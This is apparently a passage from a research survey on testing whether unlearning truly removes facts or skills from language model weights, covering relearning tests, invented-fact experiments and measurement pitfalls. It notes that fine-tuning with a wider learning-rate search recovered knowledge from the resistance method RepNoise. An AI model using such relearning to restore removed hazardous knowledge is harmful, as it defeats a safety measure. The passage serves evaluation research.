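Relearning some Korean also helps with the rest of the language, but facts can be more independent of one another. Deeb and Roger (2024) use this independence in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* to detect a trace without a filtered model. They make a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, fine-tune it on some of them, and test it on the others. Learning the year of one event shouldn't reveal the year of another, so if accuracy rises on the facts left out of fine-tuning, the weights must still have contained them.

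Relearning time often has no reliable baseline, so one test instead retrains the network on some of the removed facts and checks whether it recovers the others. This test would also suit ablated networks. Capacity freed by ablation can't supply a date that is missing from the retraining data, so any recovery of the untrained facts points to a trace of them left in the network.

Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. They then retrained it on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, this rate was at least 88 percent for every method, as long as unlearning had reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5 percent.

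The recovery rate includes correct guesses, and guessing scores 25 percent on these multiple-choice questions. If the original model scored 65 percent and the unlearned one 57.2 percent, the recovery rate would be 88 percent, but the unlearned model would have regained only about 80 percent of the original's advantage over guessing. Correcting for this makes a modest difference here and doesn't change the conclusion.

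The results differed for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35 percent, which may be little better than guessing. Retraining had brought the knowledge back in an earlier version of the data, which listed some names twice with different birthdays. Roger explains the correction in a forum post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, and warns that invented facts added by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more effective than it is. This is only one dataset, but it is another reason to choose a target from pretraining.

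A failure to recover the facts doesn't prove they are gone. A method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that retraining on some wouldn't uncover the others. To see whether the test could detect hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, so the knowledge had to be in the first half. They then froze the first half and trained the model to unlearn some of the birthdays. Accuracy on these fell to 35 percent, and retraining restored it to 83 percent. The proposed experiment would benefit from a similar check on a model known to retain a trace of the capability.

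Deeb and Roger note that their method doesn't suit skills such as coding, because practising part of a skill teaches the rest. Tests for Korean or multiplication have to rely on the filtered model and the control skill instead.

### Giving the same fact different histories

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, asks how specific a model's trace of a fact is. A model might relearn "Myrorak's element is zoridium" quickly because it remembers the fact, because it has seen the two invented words before, or because it has practised answering questions about elements.

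Zhou fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 576 invented facts, such as that Myrorak's element is zoridium. Each fact had one of three histories. In the "learned" history, the training text included the correct fact. In the "control" history, it included Myrorak and zoridium equally often, but in separate sentences. In the "wrong" history, it gave Myrorak a different element. Each fact's history changed between training runs, so no history got the easier facts. Zhou then trained the models on about 3,000 other facts and retrained copies on each original fact with a new optimizer.

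The main measure is the gain in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right answer among eight possible ones. Learned facts gained 0.177 more than control facts, averaged over several points in the first 16 updates, so their odds grew by a factor about 19 percent larger. The advantage appeared with all three random seeds. Facts with the wrong history did no better than control facts (−0.002), so practice with the question alone doesn't seem to explain the advantage. However, the wrong answer may have interfered with the right one and hidden a small benefit from practice.

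Prior learning saved about 0.69 updates, or roughly 18 percent of the 3.7 to 4 that a completely new fact needed to reach a probability of 0.9. That saving includes a head start, because the model had only partly forgotten the learned facts, and their odds were still about one and a half times those of the control facts when retraining began. Measuring gains instead of updates removes the head start but can understate the benefit of prior learning. Before any forgetting, for example, the learned facts gained far less than the control facts because they had almost nothing left to gain.

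The ablated and filtered models may also start with different losses on Korean, so the proposed experiment should report both tokens to criterion and gains from the starting point. Researchers who try to match the starting points should first measure how much models with the same history vary across seeds, then decide how similar two models have to be. Zhou planned to treat two histories as equivalent if their answer distributions were less than 0.03 apart, but models with the same history and different seeds were at least 0.040 apart on average.

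### Mistakes that could produce a false result

An ablation that damages the whole model can make two histories look alike. Zhou found a way of overwriting facts that nearly removed the gap between learned and control facts, but it raised the model's perplexity to about 1,900. Zhou excluded this method because it had narrowed the gap only by breaking the model. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) faces a similar problem and suggests varying the share of weights removed and comparing ablations that do equal damage to general language ability. In the proposed experiment, English loss after repair would be a suitable measure of that damage.

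A model can also regain the form of an answer without the knowledge behind it. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* examined the reasoning behind recovered answers to multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics. Only 40 to 47 percent of the answers seemed genuine, and the rest came with contradictory or degenerate text. To check for this, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never learned the invented birthdays. Its accuracy reached at most 31.2 percent, slightly above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Since this was the best result from many settings, the difference may be mostly chance.

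The size of the rebound, or how far accuracy rises after relearning, can also mislead. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that accuracy on computer security questions rose from 20.2 to 37.2 percent with an existing method and from 25.9 to 31.6 percent with their improved version. The rebounds differ by 11.3 points, but half of that comes from the existing method's lower starting score, which was below chance. It is safer to compare accuracy after relearning.

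Sometimes an ablation leaves a skill intact and breaks only its link to the output. Retraining only the last layer tests for this and takes little compute. If it restores most of a model's ability in Korean, for example, the ablation left that skill largely intact. *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) applied this test to a recurrent network after disabling one of its pathways. Retraining the output layer restored part of the network's performance on a memory task but almost none on a task that required tracking whether a count was odd or even, so the ablation had done more than disconnect the output.

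Testing too few learning rates can make a removal look robust. Deeb and Roger normally tried six, each double the last. For RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, they searched more widely and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. If relearning is fastest at the highest or lowest rate tested, researchers should extend the range. Tran and Woo also varied the step size when they measured relearning delay in image classifiers. Their noise-based methods still produced long delays after random images were removed.

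The experiment is practical to run on small models, but the results may not hold for large ones. A larger network may have more spare capacity, which would make emptied units matter less, and more backup components, which could leave a stronger trace. Larger networks also tend to stay plastic for longer. Running the experiment at three or more sizes would show whether the ratio changes steadily with scale. For models too large to retrain without the target, Deeb and Roger's test on independent facts can be used instead, since it needs no filtered model.
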